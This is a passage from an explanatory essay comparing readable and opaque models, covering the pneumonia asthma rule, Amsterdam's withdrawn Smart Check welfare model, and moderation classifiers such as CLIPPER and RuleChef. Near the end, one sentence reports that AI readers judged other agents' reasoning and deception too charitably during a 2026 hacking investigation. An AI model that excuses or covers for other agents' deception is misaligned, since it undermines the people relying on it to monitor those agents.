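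In a talk, Caruana (2017) imagined a model trained on a million patients with an AUC of 0.95 on test data. He said a hospital could not safely use it unless a human expert could first understand and edit it.

### The additive model of 2015

Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 records and fitted a generalized additive model with one term for each of the 46 inputs and 10 more for pairs of inputs. They also tried the method on a much larger task, predicting which patients will be back in the hospital within 30 days of going home. The table gives the AUC of each model. The last two are opaque models that combine many decision trees.

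| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model, single inputs only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive model with pairs did best on the pneumonia data and practically tied with LogitBoost on the other task. The differences on the pneumonia data are small and the test set contains only 451 deaths, so chance may explain some of them. The table has no neural network, but Caruana and colleagues say that the old networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, which would put them at about 0.86, level with the additive model. If so, the accuracy gap here is roughly zero, and under the earlier rule for weighing errors, even a small chance of finding a fault justifies the transparent model.

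The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk of death. So did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the researchers on the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, get treatment earlier and more aggressively. They recommended investigating both terms and removing or changing them if the suspicion proves correct.

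The curve for age is flat up to about 50 and climbs steeply from 66 to 90, with small, odd jumps at 67 and 86. Retirement might explain the first jump, because it can change how active people are and what insurance they have. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the second may occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or may be an accident of fitting. Readers can see the jumps in the curve, but they can't tell from it which explanation is right.

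The heart-rate curve barely changed between 40 and 120 beats per minute, where most people's heart rates lie. Caruana and colleagues checked the records and found no patient with a recorded value in that range. The database stored every normal heart rate as zero, the same code it used for a missing measurement, and 91 percent of the patients had that code.

### Editing one curve

The additive model's total score, s, is in log-odds, and the model converts it into a probability:

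probability of death = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Suppose a patient's other terms and the constant add up to −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10 percent. If asthma contributes −0.2, the total falls to −2.4 and the predicted risk to 8.3 percent. An editor can set the asthma term to zero, which brings the prediction back to 10 percent, or change it to 0.3, which raises the total to −1.9 and the risk to 13 percent.

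Deleting the asthma curve leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Caruana and colleagues shift every curve so that its average contribution over the training patients is zero, so an editor can delete one without pushing all the predictions up or down. In a neural network, by contrast, asthma affects the prediction through many weights that are also used for the other inputs.

But setting the asthma term to zero makes the model treat asthma patients like otherwise similar patients without asthma, although their risk at home is much higher. The term should be above zero, and doctors have to decide how far above, because nobody with asthma in these records stayed at home. Part of the pattern may also remain in the terms for wheezing and chronic lung disease, since many asthma patients have one or the other.

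A doctor can go through the 56 terms of the pneumonia model in an afternoon, but the model for returning patients has 4,456. Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting each patient's terms, with those that raise the risk most at the top. This works well for explaining a high score but badly for finding another error like the asthma rule, because a term that wrongly lowers the risk ends up at the bottom of the list.

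### How to find the pattern in an opaque model

Someone could have tested the neural networks for the asthma pattern without understanding their weights, by changing asthma from "no" to "yes" in a patient's record, leaving everything else alone, and checking whether the predicted risk fell. Repeating this for a few thousand patients would have given the average effect. With 46 inputs, a doctor could have written down whether each one should raise or lower the risk and had a program report every contradiction.

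Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested how well this kind of search works. They trained eight models, some transparent and some opaque, on data from a large stroke trial. They also made 24 copies and planted one flaw in each. Some copies had a reversed risk factor, so that, for example, being unconscious on arrival lowered the predicted risk of death. Others underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients or had an implausible jump in a curve. The language model GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times. It could only submit made-up patients and see the predictions, and its instructions did not mention planted flaws.

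It found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits of the flawed copies. A conventional program that Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose found all 24 flaws, but they knew the three types of flaw when they wrote it and gave it a list of established risk factors.

These results weaken the case for transparent models somewhat. The rule for weighing errors was based on the assumption that a hidden fault in the opaque model goes uncorrected. If a hospital can find most reversed risk factors with little effort by querying the opaque model, it gains less by switching to a model it can read.

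However, queries test only what someone thinks to try. Forty-six inputs form 1,035 pairs and 15,180 groups of three, and a neural network may respond oddly to any of these combinations. The additive model has only 56 terms, so a person who has looked at all of them has seen everything that affects its predictions.

### Language models as readers

A language model can also read a transparent model. Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) report in *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* that language models can describe, interpret and debug generalized additive models. They released TalkToEBM, which gives a language model the curves of an explainable boosting machine so users can ask questions about them. Such a tool might help with the 4,456 terms that no doctor will read.

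As Liu and Yang point out, nobody had tested whether the surprising patterns language models find in such curves hold up in new patients. The asthma pattern would be a poor test because it is so well known that it is probably in a language model's training data.

Their own audits give some idea of what to expect, although the language model in those audits worked from queries and did not see the curves. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60 percent were false alarms. Most of these were real jumps in the model that were too small to count, but 15 percent of the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model at all. A doctor using such a tool would need a program to filter its reports.

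Liu and Yang also asked GPT-6 Astra for relationships that a medical expert would not expect, and it listed 601 in the eight unaltered models. Only 11 percent of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6 percent of randomly chosen pairs. A simple statistical scan reached 28 percent, but it listed fewer relationships and included only its strongest candidates. After Liu and Yang removed relationships that failed a check on the training data, the two methods did about equally well, at 33 and 30 percent.

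This check on later patients helps discard noise, but it would not have caught the asthma rule, because later asthma patients would also have gone to intensive care. A language model that reads curves for a hospital should therefore also examine how doctors treated the patients, even when a surprising pattern is statistically solid.

### Whether people notice mistakes in a clear model

The asthma story suggests that people who can see how a model works will notice when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, a series of preregistered randomized experiments with 3,800 participants in total. Participants saw models that made identical predictions but differed in the number of inputs and in whether their workings were visible. Any difference in how people responded therefore came from the presentation.

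Participants who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at working out what it would predict, but no better at following its predictions when doing so would have helped. When the model made a sizable mistake, people who could see its workings were worse at noticing and correcting it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra information probably overloaded them.

This is strong evidence against a common argument for transparent models, that the people who use them every day will catch their errors. A doctor may understand that asthma subtracts 0.2 from a score and still not ask whether it should. The doctor may be even less likely to ask with a patient waiting and dozens of terms on the screen.

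The experiments are weaker evidence against inspection before use because their participants had to judge predictions. The pneumonia researchers were examining a rule about all asthma patients, and they had time to discuss it with medical colleagues who knew that it made no sense. They also had to find the fault only once, whereas a doctor on the ward would have to notice it with every asthma patient. No experiment of this kind has yet measured how often experts who review a whole model find a fault planted in it, and the weighing rule can't be applied without that number.

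Until someone measures how well doctors find such faults, a hospital could test its own reviewers by planting a few. It could reverse some risk factors in a copy of the model, as Liu and Yang did, give the copy to the doctors who will review the real one, and count how many of the planted faults they find. If they miss half, they will probably miss some real faults too.

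## A transparent model that was still withdrawn: Amsterdam's welfare check

Amsterdam tried a transparent model on real people, whereas the pneumonia researchers settled their argument before any patient depended on a model. In 2019 the city began developing Smart Check, a program that selected welfare applications for its investigators to examine. The city made the model readable, tested it for bias, corrected it, ran it on live applications in 2023 and then abandoned it. No language model wrote any part of Smart Check, which the city's own data scientists fitted to past cases. It is still a field test of what transparency achieves, whoever or whatever writes the model.

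### What Smart Check decided

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can send it to the enforcement department if it looks suspicious. Investigators can demand bank statements or summon the applicant to city hall, and they sometimes visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to city figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

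Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening, but it could not reject anyone. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, one employee checks whether a flagged application needs investigating, a second investigates it, and a third, in another department, decides. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and to find mistakes in a larger share of their applications. The newspaper Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as more to keep people out of debt than to catch cheats, because anyone who receives too much has to pay it back.

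The model was an explainable boosting machine with a curve for each of its 15 inputs, which included the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them, such as postal codes. The model flagged an application for investigation if it scored above 0.56.

Amsterdam chose a readable model so that it could show which data had led to each flag. This mattered politically because the Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The cabinet resigned over it in 2021.

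The training data, 3,400 past investigations, had two weaknesses. According to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that audited the model, more than half of these cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation. If caseworkers had judged one group more harshly, the model could learn to do the same.

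### Choosing a measure of fairness

The city had to decide what to count before it could say whether the model was biased. Lighthouse Reports published four measures of bias for the original model, and they lead to contradictory conclusions. "Blameless" here means that the application did not warrant an investigation.

| Measure (percent) | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants the model flags | 34.6 | 53.0 |
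| Applicants who are blameless and flagged | 13.7 | 17.7 |
| Blameless applicants whom the model flags | 25.9 | 43.9 |
| Flagged applicants who are blameless | 39.6 | 33.3 |

The model was biased against foreigners by the first three measures but against the Dutch by the last one, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake.

The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That choice has a cost, which follows from a simple identity:

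share of the group wrongly flagged = share of the group that is blameless × chance that a blameless member is flagged

The table implies that about 53 percent of the Dutch applicants and 40 percent of the others were blameless, though the groups may differ less than this because caseworkers supplied the labels. If the city wrongly flagged 14 percent of all applicants in each group, a blameless Dutch applicant would have a 26 percent chance of being investigated and a blameless non-Dutch applicant a 35 percent chance. If the share of blameless applicants differs between the groups, no setting of the model can equalize both rates across the groups unless it never flags a blameless person. Nobody can determine which rate matters more by reading the model.

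### The first test and the correction

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

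The city then ran the same test on its caseworkers. They were biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Ten cases with a weight of 0.8, for example, count as eight. Among applicants with a non-Western nationality, they gave less weight to those who warranted investigation and more to those who didn't. They did the reverse for applicants with a Western nationality. This reweighting weakens the statistical link between mistakes and the inputs common among non-Western applicants. The city needed applicants' nationalities to do this, although the finished model never uses them.

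On the test applications, the correction gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same share of wrongful flags. But the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked, grew. A likely reason is that nationality is not an input to the model, so the new weights could affect flags only by changing the 15 curves, which apply to everyone.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that balancing the model for one characteristic would not guarantee fairness to people with a combination of characteristics, such as women with a migration background. The city went ahead, encouraged by internal tests in which the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

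### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city put nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The model was biased again, but in the opposite direction. It was 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than foreigners.

According to Lighthouse Reports, the model also led to more investigations, though it was meant to reduce them, and it was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. But according to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to do better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. There may be no clean comparison of the two methods because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully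 replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot.

The model probably flagged too many people because it was trained on data in which more than half the cases were worth investigating, which made a threshold of 0.56 too low for ordinary applicants. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain.

Some of the gap between women and men may have been chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 women and 66 men, a gap of about 21 percent. Even if the model treated the sexes alike, a gap at least this large in either direction would turn up in roughly one pilot in five. If the model wrongly flagged more people, the same percentage gap would be less likely to be chance. Either way, the city could not rule out discrimination, which was its condition for continuing.

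In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city council agreed the following April. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

### What the readable model could not show

A model with no sensitive input can still burden one group more than another. For example, suppose there are 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 foreign applicants, and 100 in each group have made a serious mistake. The model flags anyone with three or more past addresses and uses no other information.

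| | Dutch | Foreign |
|---|---|---|
| With a mistake, three or more addresses | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Blameless, three or more addresses | 180 of 900 | 360 of 900 |

The model catches 60 mistakes among Dutch people and 60 among foreigners. It gives any two people with the same record the same answer, but it wrongly flags 360 foreigners and only 180 Dutch people, perhaps because newcomers move between short-term rentals.

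A reader of this rule sees only that people with many addresses get flagged. To discover the doubling, they also need to know how addresses and mistakes are distributed among Dutch and foreign applicants. That distribution can change. If rents rise and 405 of the 900 blameless Dutch applicants have three or more addresses the next year, the same model wrongly flags more Dutch people than foreigners. Something similar may have happened in Amsterdam, but nobody has established this.

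Earlier in the project, in late 2021, the city presented the planned model to its Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates. The council objected to the use of the applicant's year of birth as a sign of risk. In response, the city removed age and cut the number of inputs. The council needed only the list of inputs to make this objection, and a city could publish that list for an opaque model too.

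The curves also showed how each answer changed an applicant's score. Journalists with copies of the model could test this on invented applicants, and an investigator could tell a real applicant why the model had flagged them. But neither the city nor Lighthouse Reports describes anyone finding a fault in a curve. Such a fault would be harder to recognize than the wrong asthma term, which doctors could spot, because no expert knows how much a third address should add to someone's score.

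So in the rule for weighing errors, the chance of finding this kind of fault by reading the model is close to zero. Outcome tests did find it, by comparing the model's flags with what investigators later established. These tests work equally well on an opaque model.

Lighthouse Reports ran into the same limit. In 2023 the city gave Lighthouse's reporters the code and documentation, but they concluded that they could not verify the city's claims without data on applicants, which privacy law kept the city from sharing. The reporters therefore sent their tests to city officials, who ran them and returned totals for eight demographic splits, before and after the reweighting. The reporters had to trust these totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier figures.

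### Rotterdam's opaque risk score

Rotterdam used a very different model from 2017 to 2021 to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. Each year the city investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. The model, built with the consultancy Accenture, added up the outputs of 500 decision trees and had 315 inputs, including age, gender, command of Dutch and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance.

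It took Lighthouse Reports nearly two years to get what it needed to analyze the model. The city eventually released the model file but refused to share the training data. It instead sent a web page with charts of the data, and the reporters found the actual records in the page's code. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) notes that most cities are even less forthcoming.

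Since nobody could read 500 trees, the reporters queried the model. They made two copies of the records, set everyone to "woman" in one and "man" in the other, and compared the scores. On this test women were 1.25 times as likely as men to score in the top tenth. People with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to do so as people with good Dutch.

But the reporters in Rotterdam did not learn which of these people had broken the rules, so they could not work out how often the model wrongly accused someone. They could in Amsterdam, because the city ran their tests against outcomes. Access to outcomes mattered more for measuring wrongful accusations than a readable model did, though a readable model would still have saved the reporters much of the querying in Rotterdam.

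Rotterdam's code contained a script to check whether certain groups were over-represented among the high scores, but the city confirmed that it had never used the script.

### What the failure proves

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot for Amsterdam, thought the results were a reason to keep working, and he and others on the team wanted about another year to refine the model. Groot Wassink said he would have found it very hard to defend an algorithm with such bias. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, said later that it may be too early to use AI for this purpose, and that Amsterdam would not do it again.

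The Participation Council had asked the city to stop in March 2022, before the pilot began. It argued that processing everyone's personal data was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications are fraudulent. Some arithmetic supports this. Among 1,000 applicants, 30 would be committing fraud. A model that caught all 30 and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the others would also flag 97 honest people, about three quarters of everyone it flagged. The city would reply that it was also looking for honest mistakes, which are more common. The council's objection applies even if the model is fully readable and treats every group alike.

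De Zwart agreed. He told the city that it had not shown the model to be useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. He suggested searching instead for people who are entitled to welfare but never apply.

*The Limits of Ethical AI*, by the journalists at Lighthouse Reports, draws a more cautious lesson. It stresses that Amsterdam followed all the standard advice on responsible AI and still ended up with a system that was biased and no more effective than the city's caseworkers. It leaves open whether a better attempt could succeed or whether governments should not use AI for such decisions at all. One pilot with a badly set threshold isn't enough evidence to settle this, but the pilot does show that a city can explain every score and still be unable to justify using the model.

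Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping it was also a choice to rely on the caseworkers. The city's own analysis had found their decisions to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city has promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times.

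## Classifying text: moderation rules extracted from Reddit removals

Amsterdam's model learned from caseworkers' judgments, which followed a standard that nobody had fully written down. Online moderation has the same difficulty. The discussion site Reddit is divided into communities called subreddits, each with moderators who remove comments that break its rules. A rule may be as short as "Be civil", so a newcomer learns the real standard mostly by seeing which comments the moderators remove. In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) tried to turn past removals into tables that anyone can read.

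### From removals to a table of scores

The data came from an earlier project, which had recorded Reddit comments in 2016 and 2017 and checked a day later which ones moderators had removed. Kim and colleagues added comments that had stayed up, so that removed and kept comments were equally common. The resulting dataset covered 97 subreddits, with a median of about 18,000 training comments per subreddit.

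Simply counting how often a phrase occurs in removed comments works badly, because most phrases of several words are rare. Kim and colleagues therefore trained a separate copy of BERT, the small language model mentioned earlier, to score phrases for each subreddit. During training, a program cuts a random stretch out of a comment and gives BERT the two pieces separately. "You asked a stupid question" might become "a stupid" and "You asked … question". BERT scores each piece, and the program adds the scores:

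P(removed) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ + s₂))

Each s is the evidence for removing the comment minus the evidence for keeping it. If "a stupid" scores 1.2 and the rest of the comment scores 0.3, the total is 1.5, which gives an 82 percent probability of removal. Because BERT has learned to score pieces, it can later score a phrase without a surrounding comment. On its own, "a stupid" gets 77 percent.

Kim and colleagues chose which expressions to score by running the trained networks on 1,000 comments from each of 60 subreddits and collecting expressions of one to nine words from the high-scoring stretches. They kept the 10,000 most common expressions of each length, up to 90,000 in all. Every network then scored every expression, which produced a table with one column per subreddit.

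Large language models had only a small part in this. Llama-3 estimated how common each expression is, and Claude later suggested names for groups of similar insults. BERT produced all the scores. The table is therefore a readable summary of how 60 opaque networks respond to short expressions, not a transparent model written by a large AI model. *J-Miner* (2026), which recovers compact rules from language models trained as classifiers, similarly describes its rules as approximations that hold for one version of a model and one distribution of data.

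### How well short expressions predict removals

Kim and colleagues measured performance mainly with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged comments that moderators had removed, and recall is the share of removed comments that the classifier flagged.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives averages over the 97 subreddits, along with the AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks removed comments above kept ones.

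| Classifier | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, reading the whole comment | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Phrase-scoring BERT, comment in two pieces | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Phrase-scoring BERT, three-word stretches only | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| ChatGPT, given the subreddit's name | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ChatGPT, given the name and official rules | 0.68 | 0.63 |

The version that averages the scores of three-word stretches is the better guide to what a table of short expressions can do, and its F1 is 0.12 below that of ordinary BERT. Kim and colleagues say the extracted expressions effectively replicate the performance of neural moderation models, but the figures support this only for the version that reads nearly all of the comment, in two pieces.

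An F1 of 0.69 is only slightly better than the 0.67 a program would get by flagging every comment when half are removals, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. The AUC of 0.83 is more encouraging, since it shows that short expressions rank comments considerably better than ChatGPT does. But BERT still computed the scores. Kim and colleagues did not test the table alone as a classifier, which would mean looking up a comment's expressions and combining their stored scores, so the accuracy gap of a transparent version is unknown.

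ChatGPT's results show that the official rules contain little of the standard moderators apply. Giving it the rules didn't help on average. In a subreddit about fantasy football, the rules raised its F1 from 0.32 to 0.48, but BERT, trained on past removals, reached 0.82.

### What the tables revealed

In the fantasy football subreddit, high-scoring phrases included "should I use" and "thinking about starting". People write these when they want advice about their own team, and an official rule forbids separate threads about individual teams. These phrases in the table can therefore be traced to a written rule, although the data don't show whether each comment broke it.

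Other patterns had no obvious rule behind them. In a video game subreddit, the names of games and companies had high scores. Kim and colleagues read the comments and found that moderators had often removed criticism of game companies. In the politics subreddit, "do you speak english" scored 0.94, compared with an average of 0.59, because users wrote it when accusing each other of being Russian spies.

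The most worrying finding concerns the word "mod", short for moderator, which had an average score of 0.68 and scored above 0.9 in 12 subreddits. Kim and colleagues suspected that some classifiers would flag any mention of moderators, however harmless, so they had ChatGPT and Claude write 50 comments that used the word without criticizing anyone. Sixteen of the 60 classifiers flagged all 50 comments.

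Artificial comments might look odd to a classifier for other reasons, so Kim and colleagues also went back to the real ones. In 16 percent of subreddits, moderators had removed more than 90 percent of the comments containing "mod". This figure needs a correction, because half the comments in the data are removals, whereas moderators normally remove about 5 percent. A removal rate of 90 percent in the balanced data means that "mod" is nine times as common in removed comments as in kept ones. With ordinary proportions, the removal rate is

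0.05 × 9 / (0.05 × 9 + 0.95 × 1) = 32 percent

Most comments that mention moderators would therefore stay up, even in these subreddits. A classifier that removed every such comment would be much stricter than the moderators whose decisions it learned from.

As with the asthma pattern, a test on more records of the same sort would not have exposed the problem, because it would measure agreement with past removals. Somebody had to see the word near the top of a list and find it suspicious. The classifiers were opaque throughout, but Kim and colleagues found the fault by reading a summary and confirmed it with queries, so a platform could do the same and keep its neural classifier. The method can miss faults that depend on longer passages, and nobody will read all 90,000 entries per subreddit.

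Interpreting the scores is also partly guesswork. "San Francisco" and "Utah" scored unusually high in the games subreddit, which Kim and colleagues attribute to strict enforcement against off-topic comments. But a few removed comments may just have happened to mention those places. Kim and colleagues warn that such classifiers may learn accidental correlations instead of what moderators intend.

### Patterns written by language models

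CLIPPER, a program that has a language model write rules one at a time, can produce transparent classifiers for text. Its rules may use regular expressions, which are patterns that match strings of text. For example, `colou?r` matches both "color" and "colour".

Kumar and colleagues tested CLIPPER on two collections of spam and three of product, film and business reviews. In one comparison, both CLIPPER and the older rule learner SLIPPER could test only whether a text contains certain words. With 750 training examples, CLIPPER's average error was 16.4 percent and SLIPPER's was 26.0 percent. CLIPPER's error fell to 14.8 percent when the language model could read the raw text and write regular expressions.

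CLIPPER's large lead over SLIPPER is partly due to one bad result on YouTube spam, where SLIPPER had an error of 34.0 percent, worse than it had with fewer examples. An ordinary decision-tree method had an error of 6.6 percent on the same comments, lower than CLIPPER's 8.3 percent. On the reviews, though, CLIPPER with regular expressions beat both SLIPPER and the decision-tree method by at least seven points.

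These collections are old and public, so the language model may have seen them in training. Kumar and colleagues therefore also tested CLIPPER on economics abstracts whose labels appeared after the model's training ended. Its error was 6.9 percent with regular expressions and 9.0 percent when it could test only for words, compared with 8.4 percent for SLIPPER. CLIPPER's advantage on new text looks real but much smaller than on the older collections, and at this training size it depends on regular expressions.

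CLIPPER does badly when there are many categories. Kumar and colleagues tested it on choosing the right medical calculator out of 55 from a patient's notes, and its accuracy never exceeded 29 percent. SLIPPER reached 31 percent with the largest training set.

CLIPPER does much better at extracting specific values from the same kind of notes. For example, one generated rule finds a number followed by "-year-old" and returns it as the patient's age. Over ten such items, including weight and sodium level, CLIPPER's best version had an F1 of 93.7 percent. A set of regular expressions that the researchers built with Claude Fable 5.1, a far more capable model, scored 95.3. Both are readable, so the 1.6-point difference is not an accuracy gap in the sense used here. Being readable doesn't make such rules safe. Another generated rule returns "Female" if the notes contain "woman", "female" or "girl",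 so it would return "Female" for a man whose notes say he lives with a woman.

### RuleChef and the cost of staying silent

*RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026) describes a similar system with a different priority. A language model writes a set of regular expressions, a program collects their mistakes, and the model proposes repairs. The program accepts a repair only if it improves precision, or at least doesn't lower F1, on examples held back from the model. A rule that matches nothing gives no answer.

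One test was to sort messages from a bank's customers by what the customer wanted, such as an exchange rate or news of a card that hadn't arrived. RuleChef had a precision of 97.6 percent but a recall of only 61.0 percent, because its 126 rules matched fewer than two thirds of the messages. Kumar and colleagues compared RuleChef with CLIPPER on five such categories, using the same language model for both. With 200 training messages, CLIPPER's error rate was 8.0 percent and RuleChef's was 39.7 percent. The comparison puts RuleChef at a disadvantage, because every message it left unlabeled received the most common label, which was usually wrong.

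The banking messages also allow a rare measurement of the accuracy gap. Kovács and colleagues report two results on what appear to be the same 200 test messages. A large language model asked directly scored 98.0 percent, and a simple classifier using a neural network's representation of each message scored 95.0 percent. CLIPPER scored 92.0 percent, 6 points below the best opaque result. The phrase dictionary described earlier trailed BERT by 4 to 6 points, so a gap of around 5 points may be typical for short texts with fairly clear categories.

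If a readable model were 6 points less accurate than an opaque classifier, it would make 6,000 more errors per 100,000 comments. Suppose 1 percent of comments mention moderators and the opaque classifier wrongly removes them all, making 1,000 errors. Even if this fault were certain to be present, and certain to come to light in a readable model, each of these removals would have to count as six ordinary errors to justify the switch. A community might well give them that much weight, because silencing complaints about moderators protects them from criticism. For most faults of this size, the opaque classifier would still be the better choice.

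RuleChef's results on court decisions show that patterns suit text with a fixed format. The task was to find personal information that must be hidden before publication. The rules did better than a large language model asked directly at finding dates, case numbers and quantities, but worse at finding names, places and organizations. On 127 full documents, a neural network trained for the task found 92 percent of the identifying details, while 22 rules found 72 percent, so a court that relied on the rules alone would publish more than a quarter of them.

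The rules were easy to repair. One of them had labeled case numbers such as 1432/03 as quantities. Kovács and colleagues told the language model in one sentence not to match that format, and the F1 for quantities rose from 5.7 to 35.6 percent. The round of feedback, which also covered two other rules, took 92 seconds. But the score for demographic details, which had received no feedback, fell by 2.7 points. Finished rules always give the same answer to the same text, so the repair must have changed something else. After the language model edits a rule set, someone has to compare the whole set with the old one, because an instruction about one rule doesn't guarantee that the others stay the same.

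### Hate speech and toxicity

Spam, reviews and banking messages are easier to classify than most of the text that moderators handle. Neither CLIPPER nor RuleChef has a published result on hate speech or toxicity, and we know of no other test that applies patterns written by a language model to such text. Older results with patterns that people chose give some idea of what to expect.

*POTATO* (2022) describes a tool that helps people write patterns that match the grammar of a sentence. When eight patterns were used to detect offensive language in German social media posts, 92% of the posts they flagged were offensive (precision), but they found only 28% of the offensive posts (recall).

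A long list of banned words has the opposite weakness of flagging too many harmless posts. *Duluth at SemEval-2019 Task 6* (2020) compared a list of 563 terms with two machine-learning systems in a 2019 competition to identify offensive tweets. All three were right 80 percent of the time. Of 240 offensive tweets, the list caught 128, while the learned systems caught 80 and 88. But the list also flagged 62 harmless tweets, compared with 11 and 18 for the learned systems. Equally accurate filters can therefore differ widely in how many people's harmless posts they would remove.

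*Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2025) describes a different approach to readable hate speech detection. A large language model converts each message into a set of adjectives, and a small classifier uses them to decide whether the message is hate speech. A reader can see how the adjectives lead to the decision, but not how the language model does the difficult step of understanding the message and choosing the adjectives. The language model also has to run on every message.

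### Where patterns fail

Suppose a forum removes every comment that contains "vermin", "idiot" or "queer". The comments below are invented.

| Comment | What the rule does | What a moderator would want |
|---|---|---|
| "Proud to be queer, see you all at the march" | Removes it | Keep it: the speaker has reclaimed the word |
| "A stranger called my son vermin today" | Removes it | Keep it: the speaker is quoting an insult |
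| "Lovely. Another brilliant thought from your sort" | Keeps it | Remove it: the praise is ironic |
| "You absolute 1di0t" | Keeps it | Remove it: the spelling is new |

New spellings are the easiest to fix. The pattern `[i1]d[i1][o0]t` matches "idiot", "1di0t" and six other variants. It doesn't match "i-d-i-o-t", so the rule's writer has to add another pattern once somebody tries that. If the rule is published, people can test their spellings against it before they post. *J-Miner* acknowledges this risk for the rules it recovers, but argues that they are too approximate to show people exactly how to evade moderation.

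Quotation is harder to handle. An exception for comments that contain "called" would protect the parent's complaint, but also "They called you vermin and they were right". An author can keep adding exceptions, but each one makes the list harder to read. *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (Li, Gilad and colleagues, 2025) contains a mild example of this problem. It starts from a keyword rule that treats any product review containing "star" or "stars" as positive, which is wrong for "one star". Their program repairs the rule by labeling reviews that also contain "one" as negative. The repaired rule would misjudge "five stars, this is the one to buy".

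The meaning of reclaimed words and irony often depends on facts outside the comment. "Nice work, genius" is a compliment after someone solves a problem and an insult after someone breaks the server. A classifier that sees only those words, even the largest neural network, must give the same answer both times. The Reddit classifiers had this limit because their data left out the comment each person was replying to. With the earlier comments included, a language model can often tell the two cases apart, but a regular expression would need a separate condition for each kind of context that changes the meaning.

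### A readable policy with an opaque reader

Platforms can also write a policy in plain language and have a language model apply it. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) presents a model built for this. Moderators can change the policy without retraining the model. With 9 billion parameters, it is small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and it classifies a post in less than a fifth of a second. Its developers report that it is at least as accurate as the largest models in seven areas, including hate speech and harassment, at about 1 percent of their size. Chakrabarti and Willner work for Zentropi, the company behind the model, so independent tests would be useful.

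Such a system isn't transparent, even though anyone can read its policy, because billions of parameters determine how the model applies that policy. Reading "remove attacks on people because of their religion" doesn't reveal whether the model will count a particular joke as an attack. With a regular expression, the computer follows the same text that people read.

*Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which two language models of similar size judged the same posts using the same short definition of violent content. One model had an F1 of 0.66 and the other 0.78. Nobody could have predicted this difference by reading the definition they shared.

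Wu and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a language model can also write the policy. Their model started from the short definition, searched the web, and compiled a longer set of rules. With the longer policies, average F1 over five kinds of harmful content rose from 0.75 to 0.79 for one reading model and from 0.81 to 0.83 for the other. Both models scored 0.81 on hate speech. The policies were less useful for financial advertisements, where a company's own experts knew requirements that weren't on the web. A better policy can therefore make an opaque classifier more accurate without making it easier to inspect.

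Opaque AI readers can also have biases that matter for safety work. Kumar and colleagues recount that researchers investigating a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face found that AI readers tended to describe other agents' reasoning and deception too charitably. So the researchers worked with AI agents to write simple regular expressions for classifying messages, rather than having the agents classify the messages directly.

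### Rules, labels and prompts in the hands of users

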